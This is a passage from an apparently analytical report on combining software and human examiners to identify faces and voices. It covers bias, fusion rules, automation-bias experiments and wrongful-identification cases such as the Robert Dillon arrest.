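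Training can't quickly create that experience. In *Talker identification under adverse auditory conditions* (2026), repeated practice with a voice helped only some people, and only slightly. The experiment used only four speakers, all women. *Implicit voice learning through discrimination outperforms explicit listen-and-memorize tasks* (2026) tentatively suggests that analysts would learn a target's voice better by repeatedly judging whether two clips match than by trying to memorise it.

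Poor sound and strong emotion also make voices harder to recognize. Noise and telephone lines significantly impaired identification in the same four-speaker experiment. *Speaker Sex Perception from Spontaneous and Volitional Nonverbal Vocalizations* cites studies in which listeners struggled to match emotional speech with neutral speech heard at another time. It also found that people sometimes misjudge even a speaker's sex from cries and similar sounds.

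Expectation is a more serious problem, because it can make a wrong identification feel like recognition. On a bad line, an analyst who expects a message from a certain leader may mistake another older man with the right accent for him. Basu and colleagues raise the same concern about witnesses who hear only the suspect's voice instead of a line-up of similar voices.

An impersonator copies the accent, rhythm and favourite phrases that people familiar with the speaker have learned to notice, and a voice clone can also copy the sound of the voice. A listener who knows the speaker well may therefore be right that a recording sounds exactly like him, even if the recording is a forgery.

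An agency can test how reliably a veteran analyst recognises a target. It could play the analyst unlabelled clips of the target and of similar men, recorded in the same way as the disputed message, and count the right and wrong answers. The figures below are invented.

| Who is speaking | Clips the analyst attributes to the target | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 90 of 100 | – |
| Other men with the same accent | 3 of 100 | 90/3 = 30 |
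| Skilled impersonators of the target | 60 of 100 | 90/60 = 1.5 |

If this analyst said "that's him", it would be useful evidence that the speaker isn't some other man from the region, but almost no evidence that he isn't a skilled impersonator. The clips must be new to the analyst, who might otherwise remember the recording instead of recognising the voice.

### When case facts change the comparison

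Contextual bias occurs when information that has nothing to do with the face or voice changes an expert's comparison. The best-known demonstration comes from fingerprints. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested five experienced examiners. Each unknowingly re-examined a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague told each examiner that the prints were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original answer.

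Five people are too few to show how often this happens, and they examined prints rather than faces or voices. But the prints had not changed, so either the story or ordinary inconsistency between two examinations must account for the different answers. Face and voice comparisons also involve judgement, especially with covert recordings, so their examiners are unlikely to be immune.

Intelligence analysts are particularly exposed to bias from other evidence because they normally work with the whole file. An analyst may know that an informant has placed the target in the building, that a drone is waiting and that the director believes it is him. If these facts push the analyst towards hearing the target's voice, the report will present the voice as separate evidence supporting the informant's tip, and the agency will count the tip twice. Basu and colleagues describe the same problem in trials,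 where other evidence shapes a listener's identification and the court then treats the identification as independent support for that evidence.

The most direct protection is to keep such facts from the person making the comparison. A colleague can give the examiner the recordings and any necessary details about the microphone, language and date, but withhold the informant's report. The examiner should describe the unknown face or voice in writing before seeing or hearing the known one, so that the suspect's features don't influence what the examiner notices. A second examiner should work without knowing the first one's answer.

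A veteran can only recognise a target they already know, so the agency can't withhold all background information from them. It can still hide which recording matters by mixing it with clips of other speakers, and can write down the veteran's answer before revealing the software's result.

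## Combining independent machine and human judgements

An agency that keeps the software's score from its examiner has two separate answers to the same question. Fusion combines them by a rule fixed in advance, such as averaging, so nobody has to decide case by case which answer to believe. Showing the examiner the score and asking for a verdict instead can reduce accuracy, because people sometimes overrule the software when it is right. The evidence on fusion comes from tests with photographs and from other fields, so applying it to covert recordings is an inference.

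### Why two judges can do better than one

A second judge helps if the two make their mistakes on different recordings. Guo, Wu and Yiu use a standard formula for how often both are wrong in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026):

both wrong = e₁ × e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates, and r is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if the judges have equal error rates and always err on the same recordings. The table applies the formula to two judges who each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no comparisons wrong.

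| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Judges disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

With a correlation of 0.7, agreement between the judges is only slightly more reliable than one judge's opinion alone. Disagreement shows that one judge is wrong, but a rule for combining their judgements gains from this only if it can identify which one. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists two conditions for a team to outperform its members: their errors must differ, and each member must tend to be more confident when right.

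In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how similarly people and neural networks classify pictures. They had 145 people and five networks sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. They assumed that each judge, human or machine, forms a hidden score for every category, usually higher for the right one, and that two judges' scores are correlated. They estimated the correlation from pictures with known answers, then calculated the most probable category for a new picture from both judges' answers and confidence.

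The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. A person and a machine therefore supply more separate information than two judges of the same kind. In the model, the strength of a pair depends on the human's strength h, the machine's strength m and their correlation r:

strength of pair = √((h² + m² − 2rhm) / (1 − r²))

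Strength here means how clearly a judge's hidden scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If each judge has a strength of 1, a person and a machine with a correlation of 0.4 have a combined strength of 1.20, while two machines with a correlation of 0.7 have a combined strength of 1.08. But if the person is only half as strong as the machine, their combined strength is just 1.01, so a second machine would help more. With these correlations, the person has to be about 80 per cent as strong as the machine to be the better partner. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that a mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines only within a narrow band of accuracy differences.

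Confidence ratings also made a large difference. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 63.6 per cent of the time when the model used only their answers. Asking people whether their confidence was low, medium or high raised this to 68.6 per cent. Adding the machine's confidence and a correction for each judge's habitual mistakes raised it to 74.8 per cent. The pictures showed objects rather than faces, but an agency can easily ask examiners for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no.

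### Averaging ratings

The simplest way to combine an examiner with software is to put both on one scale and average them. Phillips and colleagues rescale the software's scores to the range of the human ratings:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating

Suppose the scores in a collection of pairs run from 0.10 to 0.90 and the ratings from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person). A score of 0.70 becomes +1.5 on the rating scale. If the examiner rated that pair −1, the average is +0.25, which leans slightly towards a match.

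This rule needs no likelihood ratios, but its result is not a probability and depends on the other pairs in the collection. If a single pair had scored 1.70, the score of 0.70 would become −0.75 and the average would lean towards the conclusion that the samples come from different people. An agency should therefore set the scale using a large set of known pairs before it looks at the case.

### One conflict and several answers

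In an invented case, other intelligence gives prior odds of 1 to 10 that the man in a video is a certain commander, a probability of about 9 per cent. The software's likelihood ratio is 100 in favour of a match. The examiner, working separately, leans the other way with a ratio of 5 against, or 1/5. Multiplying gives:

posterior odds = 1/10 × 100 × 1/5 = 2

The odds are 2 to 1 that he is the commander, a probability of 67 per cent. Adding base-10 logarithms gives the same result, because −1 + 2 − 0.7 = 0.3 and 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2.

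The agency could instead turn each judgement into a probability and average the two. The odds are 10 to 1 (91 per cent) with the software alone and 1 to 50 (2 per cent) with the examiner alone. The average is about 46 per cent, so the commander is slightly less likely than not to be the man in the video.

| Rule | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| Multiply the prior odds by both likelihood ratios | 67% |
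| Average the two probabilities | 46% |
| Average the logarithms of the two posterior odds | 31% |
| Multiply the two posterior odds | 17% |

The last rule is a mistake. Each set of posterior odds already contains the prior, so multiplying them counts the low prior twice. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the correction, in which π is the prior probability:

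combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π) / π

In this case the correction multiplies the result by 10 and brings it back to 2 to 1. An agency can avoid the problem by asking each judge for a likelihood ratio and applying the prior once.

### What each rule assumes

Multiplying is correct if both ratios are well calibrated, both compare the same alternatives, and the two judges' errors are independent. Two ratios that favour the same conclusion then give stronger evidence together than either does alone. If the examiner had also reported a ratio of 100 in favour, the probability would be 99.9 per cent. Averaging the two probabilities would leave it at 91 per cent, because an average cannot exceed the higher figure.

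Averaging probabilities is correct for a different problem, in which each figure applies to one possible situation and nobody knows which situation is real. Suppose an agency has two reference photographs labelled with the commander's name, but only one shows him. If the first is genuine, the man in the video has a 91 per cent chance of being the commander. If the second is genuine, the chance is 2 per cent. If both photographs are equally likely to be genuine, the overall chance is the average, about 46 per cent. If the first had a 70 per cent chance of being genuine, the weighted average would be 64 per cent. The same reasoning applies if one of two methods is invalid for a recording and nobody knows which.

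Tammet and colleagues simulated both kinds of problem and scored each rule by how well its probabilities matched the outcomes. When the reports rested on independent evidence, averaging achieved about four-fifths of the benefit of multiplying. When the reports described alternative situations, multiplying did worse than always answering "50 per cent". Multiplying is therefore the riskier choice if the analyst has misunderstood how the judgements are related.

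Averaging the logarithms of the odds, known as logarithmic pooling, gives more weight to a judge who is nearly certain. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it typically predicts real events better than averaging probabilities, although simple averages often beat more elaborate methods that fit their test data too closely. Tammet and colleagues show that logarithmic pooling is exactly right if both judges double the logarithm of the odds their evidence justifies, as an examiner does by reporting 25 to 1 when tests support only 5 to 1. If only the examiner exaggerates in this way, the agency should halve the logarithm of the examiner's ratio and leave the software's unchanged.

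### The 2025 study of human and machine pairs

The most direct evidence on combining machine and human judgements of faces comes from a study by Phillips and colleagues, published in October 2025. They reused the answers of 73 people to 84 pairs of photographs. Half the pairs showed the same person twice, and half showed two different people. The participants were 27 facial examiners, 32 students, and 14 people without face identification training who were attending a specialist meeting and wanted to do well. They saw each pair for 30 seconds and rated it on a five-point scale. A neural network published in 2015 compared the same photographs.

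The researchers averaged the ratings of every possible pair of people (2,628 pairs), and also averaged each person's ratings with the network's. For each pairing, they subtracted the better partner's AUC from the AUC of the averaged ratings, so a positive result meant that averaging had helped.

Fusion helped most when the partners were about equally accurate, a pattern Phillips and colleagues call the proximal accuracy rule. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the benefit was −0.74 for two people and −0.90 for a person with the machine. When they repeated the analysis on the 184 people and 20 difficult pairs from the 2018 test, using that test's best algorithm, the correlations were −0.70 and −0.85.

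Combining a person's answers with the machine's could give better results than the machine alone, even when the person was less accurate, provided the gap in accuracy was not too large. The researchers call the range of gaps in which fusion helps the critical fusion zone. They found its limit by trying different cut-offs, averaging the two sets of answers when the gap was below the cut-off and using the machine alone when it was above.

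| Result (AUC except where stated) | Main test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 73 | 184 |
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everybody fused with the machine, average | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people within the zone fused, average | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Largest gap at which fusion helped | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Least accurate useful person | 0.855 | 0.770 |

In the main test, the researchers combined each person's judgements with the machine's. For about a quarter of the people, the combined result was less accurate than the machine alone, and the worst pairing scored only 0.874. In the repeat, the average score across all pairings was lower than the machine's own score. An agency that averages in a person's opinion as a safeguard, without testing that person, may therefore make its identifications less accurate.

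An agency cannot adopt the limits of 0.092 and 0.188 as constants. One is about twice the other, and the researchers chose each using the same photographs on which they measured the benefit, which tends to overstate it. The algorithms they tested are also old. If a current algorithm has an AUC of 0.998 on clear photographs, combining its judgements with a partner's can raise the AUC by at most 0.002. Fusion can help more on poor footage, where software makes more mistakes, but this study does not show how large the zone would be there.

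### When to fuse and when to use the better judge alone

An agency can find the largest accuracy gap at which averaging still helps by testing its software and examiners on the same pairs, which should have known answers and resemble its real cases. If an examiner is nearly as accurate as the software, the agency should average their results and check on new pairs that the average is more accurate than either alone. If the gap is large, it should use only the more accurate of the two. The test needs many pairs, because with only 20, a few lucky answers can change whether an examiner's accuracy seems close enough to the software's for averaging.

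For unfamiliar voices, using the software alone will often be best, since none of the untrained listeners Basu and colleagues tested did as well as the software. Whether software or an examiner is more accurate can also depend on the material. Software may be better on ordinary portraits, while an examiner may be better on a sharp photograph that shows a small scar. A single overall accuracy figure for each would not show that difference.

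The fusion zone exists because a simple average gives a weak judge as much influence as a strong one. In Steyvers and colleagues' formula, which assumes the best possible weights, a weaker partner never reduces the pair's strength. But an agency has to estimate those weights, and with only a few dozen test pairs it may lose more accuracy by estimating them badly than it could gain by including the weaker judge. Choosing between an equal average and the better judge alone is therefore a reasonable compromise.

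### When two judgements are not two pieces of evidence

An accurate examiner and accurate software will often agree because both are right, so agreement alone does not show that their judgements are dependent. Their errors are dependent if they tend to make the same mistakes, for example if the examiner wrongly matches different people mainly in pairs that the software also scores highly. A shadow across a blurred face could cause both errors by making the jaw look narrower than it is.

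*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show how much independence matters. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5 per cent, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1 per cent. If the second flag only repeats the first, the probability stays at 6.5 per cent. The figures would be the same for two judges with the same error rates looking for one man among 1,000.

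An analyst who has seen the software's score and gone along with it has supplied a repeated flag. Treating it as fresh support is what Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. They measure the overlap between a person and a machine as:

overlap = clues that both use / all clues the machine uses

If the machine uses eight clues and the person already has six of them, the overlap is 0.75. In the model, people who correctly allow for the overlap never do worse with the machine's answer than without it. People who ignore the overlap can do worse with a weak machine than with none, because they count the shared clues twice.

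Down-weighting reduces this double counting. The agency multiplies the logarithm of each likelihood ratio by a weight w before adding them:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × (log LR₁ + log LR₂)

The table uses weights from Tammet and colleagues' simulations. Both judges report a ratio of 10 in favour of a match, and the prior odds are 1 to 10.

| What the judges relied on | Weight | Combined ratio | Probability of a match |
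|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 1 | 100 | 91% |
| One shared and one separate observation each | 0.6 | 16 | 61% |
| The same evidence | 0.5 | 10 | 50% |

With a weight of 0.5, two identical reports count as one. The weight of 0.6 was best for judges with particular accuracies, and it still left some error because the right correction varied from case to case. Ideally the agency would subtract the shared evidence once. When the judges agree, that evidence probably supported their conclusion, so subtracting it weakens the conclusion. When they conflict, it could have supported either one. Applying the weight of 0.6 to the conflict over the commander would lower the probability from 67 to 38 per cent, but the correct adjustment might be upwards.

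Measuring the dependence is better than guessing a weight. The agency can work out the examiner's likelihood ratio using only pairs to which the software gave a similar score:

combined ratio = software's ratio × examiner's ratio among pairs with that score

Suppose an examiner declares a match for 90 per cent of same-person pairs and 18 per cent of different-person pairs, a ratio of 5. Among pairs that the software scored highly, the figures are 90 and 60 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. If the software's ratio is 100, the combined ratio is 100 × 1.5, or 150. Multiplying by 5 instead would overstate it as 500. Using the lower ratio is especially important after a gallery search, because the software has picked out the strangers most likely to fool the examiner as well.

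The examiners in such a test must work as they do in real cases. If they normally see the software's score first, results from examiners who worked without it will not apply. The agency could then test the examiner's final answer as a single judgement that already includes the score, and not count the score again. To get a second judgement, it would need an examiner who has not seen the score.

### Combining faces, voices and several algorithms

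Adding the log likelihood ratios for a face and a voice worked well in NIST's 2024 evaluation, where the two systems' errors were largely separate. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (2022) describes the same procedure of calibrating each kind of evidence separately and then adding the results for other combinations. Likelihood ratios of 50 for the face and 20 for the voice combine to give 1,000, as long as the face and voice are both genuine and belong to one person.

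Several algorithms that analyse one picture are more likely to share mistakes. An agency also has to calibrate their scores before combining them, as *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019) does for software that recognises people from the area around the eyes. Logistic regression can calibrate and combine the scores in one step:

log likelihood ratio = a + b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂

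The agency fits the three numbers a, b₁ and b₂ to known same-person and different-person pairs. Because the regression uses both scores together, an algorithm that largely repeats the other adds little to the total. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) describes software that combines speaker recognition systems and can also include a term for the quality of the two recordings. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) uses the method on written texts, so the method is not limited to one kind of evidence.

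An examiner's rating could be one of the scores in the regression, which would then account for both the examiner's accuracy and the overlap with the software, without a fusion zone or a guessed weight. The obstacle is time, since fitting the regression reliably might take hundreds of known pairs, and careful examiners work slowly.

A second algorithm may add little once an examiner and a good algorithm have both judged a pair. In the 2018 test, Phillips and colleagues found no significant improvement when they added the second-best algorithm to the combination of an examiner and the best algorithm. But that combination already had a median AUC of 1.0, so there was almost no room to improve.

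### Weighting judges by tested performance

When experts differ in ability, an agency can give more weight to those with better records. The best-known method is the classical model that Roger Cooke published in 1991, which Calleo (2026) sets out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows but they do not. For each unknown quantity they give a low, a middle and a high value, which should be the points they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below.

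These values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer in the lowest band, nine in each middle band and one in the highest. The model measures the mismatch as:

T = 2N × sum of [s × ln(s / p)] over the four bands

N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a band, and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. One with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges missed half the answers, scores about 0.0001.

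Experts could protect their calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score that rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is proportional to:

calibration score × information score

Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. The organiser sets that minimum at the level where the panel's combined answer scores best on the seed questions, then takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' probabilities. If one expert has a calibration score of 1 and an information score of 1, and another has 0.62 and 2, they get weights of about 45 and 55 per cent. The second expert is slightly less calibrated but gets more weight because they gave narrower ranges.

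Cooke designed the model for estimating quantities, so in attribution it is better suited to setting the prior than to judging the comparison. For example, a panel could use it to estimate how many men had access to a phone. For yes-or-no judgements, an agency would need an adapted version. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tests one on panels of AI models answering multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 85.85 per cent with five seed questions per subject to 87.42 per cent with fifty. Weighting the models by their plain accuracy gave about 85.1 per cent regardless of the number of seed questions.

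The model probably needs more than ten seed questions, according to a recommendation cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), and answering them takes experts' time. Some of the evidence for the model is also weak. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises a comparison that tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, using a measure built from the model's own two scores. An agency should set aside some cases with known answers to check whether the weighted panel does better than a plain average.

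Calleo also points out that errors on seed questions often share a cause. If 20 test clips all come from one bad radio link, a fault on that link could make a good listener look unreliable on all of them. In Calleo's simulations, this dependence caused up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts to fail a test that only 5 per cent should have failed. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. An agency testing its analysts should therefore use clips from different speakers, days and communication links.

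## How people use the machine's answer

In police and border work, people usually see the software's result before they decide. This can lead to two opposite errors: automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer when one's own evidence should have corrected it, and disuse, which is overruling a machine that is right. Automation bias is much better known because of wrongful arrests, but disuse caused about three times as many errors in the two experiments where these errors can be counted.

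### Decisions under time pressure

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 78 pairs of faces to 129 American adults, few if any of whom compared faces for a living. Half the pairs showed the same person and half showed two different people. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then judged whether the faces matched and rated their confidence, saw a face recognition system's verdict, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

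The system was partly simulated. A real neural network had classified all 78 pairs correctly, and the researchers reversed its answers on six pairs that had scored close to its threshold. This lowered its accuracy to 92.3 per cent, the figure they gave participants. In the table, the unaided figures for each viewing time are derived from the published averages.

| Viewing time | Right before seeing the verdict | Right afterwards | Answers changed |
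|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |
| All | 65.3% | 78.9% | 16.5% |

The system helped people most, and they changed their answers most often, when they had the least time to look. But even with 10 seconds, they scored 12.5 percentage points lower than the system alone.

The published counts allow an estimate of where the errors came from. Participants gave 10,062 final answers, of which about 2,120 were wrong. In roughly 1,550 of these, the participant contradicted a correct answer from the system. The other 570 or so were on pairs the system also got wrong. If all 129 participants had copied the system every time, they would have made only the system's errors, 774 in total.

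On the six pairs the system got wrong, its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44 per cent of its starting level after a 2-second view, 45 per cent after 5 seconds and 31 per cent after 10. Participants switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant. With only two system errors per condition, the experiment could not show whether hurried people accept more of a machine's mistakes.

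Whether people switched to the system's answer depended much more on their own doubt than on whether the system was right. Participants who had been guessing switched on 30 per cent of pairs when it was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched on 6.7 per cent of pairs in both cases.

Unlike the participants, an intelligence analyst can usually look at the pictures again after seeing a surprising result, which might catch more errors. The time limit applied only to viewing, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer. Hua and colleagues had first run the experiment with an easier set of faces, and the results were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

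### Labels that people try to ignore

People find it hard to disregard a verdict once they have seen it. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), students judged 210 pairs of faces, each labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was right for 60 per cent of pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest. One group of 30 was told to ignore the labels, and another 30 were told to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

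| Instruction and type of pair | Accuracy with right label | With "unresolved" | With wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore labels, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check labels, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check labels, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students who tried to check the labels were misled more than those who tried to ignore them. A third group saw no wrong labels for the first two-thirds of the session, and at first the screen also confirmed the right answer after each pair. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy was lower with wrong labels than with right ones, by 25 percentage points on same-person pairs and 39 on different-person pairs. The 39-point figure is uncertain, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that part. The drop in accuracy is still a concern for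 agencies, whose software may be right for months before it makes a serious mistake.

The "unresolved" label matters because agencies often pass inconclusive results to a person. It harmed the students' accuracy less than a wrong label did, but they still did not judge the unresolved pairs carefully and independently. In the third group, accuracy on unresolved pairs of different people was as low as 40 per cent, worse than guessing. The students had probably got used to answering "same", because more than nine in ten pairs in the experiment showed the same person.

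In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 343 volunteers 12 pairs of faces to compare. Some pairs had no label, and others were labelled "same" or "different", supposedly by a computer or another person. Volunteers wrongly accepted 25 per cent of different-person pairs as matches when the label was "same" and 17 per cent when it was "different". They also recognised more of the genuine matches under a "same" label (72 per cent against 66). The labels did not change their ability to tell faces apart, but volunteers needed less resemblance to declare a match when the label was "same".

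The label influenced volunteers equally strongly whether it came from a computer or a person, although more of them said they distrusted identifications made by people than by computers. An agency that hides the software's score but tells the second examiner the first one's conclusion therefore leaves much of this influence in place.

### Random scores and random histories

A candidate list can bias a reviewer in more ways, because each face may come with a score, a rank and a police record. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 American adults to compare a surveillance picture of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly described one candidate as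 having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one as having served in the Coast Guard.

| Random information | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
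| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Participants rated a face as more like the robber's when it had a high score, but they were not more likely to pick it. A criminal record had a smaller effect on the ratings, but the man who had one received about half of all identifications. Being in prison during the robbery did not help a candidate. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" but did not realise that it gave the candidate an alibi.

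The two tasks do not show that histories sway people more than scores, because the score task used only white men's faces and the history task only black men's. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare, which leaves more room for bias. Most participants also did badly on a check of whether they had paid attention. The right man was never on the list, so the experiment cannot show how often a high score helps people find him.

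Participants could answer "none of them", but 74 per cent picked somebody in the score task and 57 per cent in the history task. When the target is not in the gallery, a human reviewer may name a stranger from the list as the suspect, even without a misleading score.

### Trust, and a system that made no mistakes

In real checks most people are who they claim to be, so a reviewer sees few mismatches. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues reproduced this in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) with 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people. Their system judged every pair correctly, and they told participants that it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests. One group of 54 Londoners saw the system's similarity score, with 0.5 as the threshold. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

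Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody in either group reached 100 per cent, although they could have done so by copying the system. The group that saw only verdicts soon began to answer "match" more often, so they missed more of the rare mismatches. This shift was smaller in the group that saw scores, because a score just over 0.5 showed them that the verdict was less certain.

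People may overrule a good system partly because their judgements of resemblance differ from its scores. When Mueller and colleagues asked another group to rate how alike the faces were, the ratings correlated at only about 0.5 with the system's scores for pairs showing the same person. A reviewer may reject a correct match simply because the two pictures look different.

General attitudes to AI did not predict how well those participants used the system. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, found that trust in the particular tool did matter. The study tested 160 people with a system that was right 95 per cent of the time. With its help, their average accuracy rose from 82.2 to 91.3 per cent. The 130 people who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not.

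Trust also made people accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs the system misjudged, people who trusted it and people who did not were both correct about 78 per cent of the time without its verdict. When shown the wrong verdict, those who trusted the system were correct 53 per cent of the time, and those who did not were correct about 67 per cent of the time. These pairs account for only about a quarter of the final errors, however. In the rest, the system was right and the person overruled it, as in the time-pressure experiment.

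With the system's help, 15 of the 160 participants judged every pair correctly, and 74 did at least as well as the system alone. Those 74 had also been more accurate than the others without help. Participants' confidence in their own ability was almost unrelated to their accuracy, so an agency looking for such reviewers would have to test them with and without the software.

The average results are consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis covering many kinds of task. It found that people with AI help generally did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat the better of the two where people outperformed the AI, and to fall short where the AI outperformed people. In the face experiments with realistic systems, the software was far more accurate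 than the participants, so participants using it were likely to do worse than the software alone. An experienced examiner working on footage on which the software fails might do better, but none of these experiments tested trained facial examiners.

### How reviews fail in policing

New York's police rules require a second examiner and a supervisor to check a possible face match before investigators receive it. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* summarises a report by the city's police watchdog on how this worked. About a third of the Intelligence Division's recorded searches in 2024 and 2025 carried a note that no supervisor had reviewed them, though some may not have broken the written rules, which the watchdog found ambiguous. Police units also failed to document the second examiners' checks, so nobody can say how many took place or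 how often the examiner disagreed.

The watchdog warned that separate record systems could lead to duplicate searches with conflicting results. The Legal Aid Society (2025), whose complaint prompted the inquiry, alleges a similar case, in which a unit in the Intelligence Division ran its own search and found a possible match after the department's main face identification section had found none. Such a match is weaker evidence than it appears, because every extra search is another chance to find a lookalike. Any report of the match should therefore mention the earlier failed search. The department says it has since brought the division's searches into one centre and moved requests into a central system.

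British inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match needed corroboration. A match is not legal evidence of identity, but about a third of 779 Police National Database users surveyed were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that the inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. The Home Office had presented human checking as the safeguard against biased results from this database.

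### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon at his home in Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. A database had flagged him as a "93% match", according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Dillon is suing, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations. The picture came from grainy surveillance footage, and the search used a system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office that held more than 38 million images in 2022. An officer in Jacksonville Beach treated the result as a near-certain identification, then obtained a second identification from a photo line-up.

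The witness was a manager who recognised the suspect as a regular customer but had not seen the incident, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification*. Her identification added little to the evidence against Dillon. As the complaint explains, the software had picked him because he resembled the man in the footage, whereas police normally choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble the person they suspect. Dillon was therefore likely to look more like the man in the footage than anybody else in the line-up did, whether or not he was guilty. The ACLU says that witnesses wrongly picked the software's candidate in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match.

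The officer also had evidence against the identification. The complaint alleges that licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the area around the date of the incident, and that the officer left this out of his request for an arrest warrant. Dillon lived 300 miles away, so he was unlikely to be a regular customer.

The local force's written policy did not prevent the arrest. It described face matches as investigative leads only, but according to the complaint it did not specify what an officer must check before seeking a warrant. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition boom tests governance and public trust*, the Pinellas sheriff's office blames the officer and his force for wrongly claiming that a face match establishes probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

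An intelligence agency could repeat the line-up mistake by showing the top candidate's photograph to an informant who has met the target. If the informant says it is the target, the agency has learned mainly that the software found a good lookalike. Asking the informant about something the software could not have used, such as the target's height or gait, would be a better test.

### Mobile Fortify

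US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government records for their faces. Mother Jones describes its use on Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a US citizen whom agents questioned at Minneapolis airport on January 7, 2026. He says the app identified him as someone called Ali. The agents tried to scan him again, could not identify him and left. The Department of Homeland Security declined to answer questions about the encounter.

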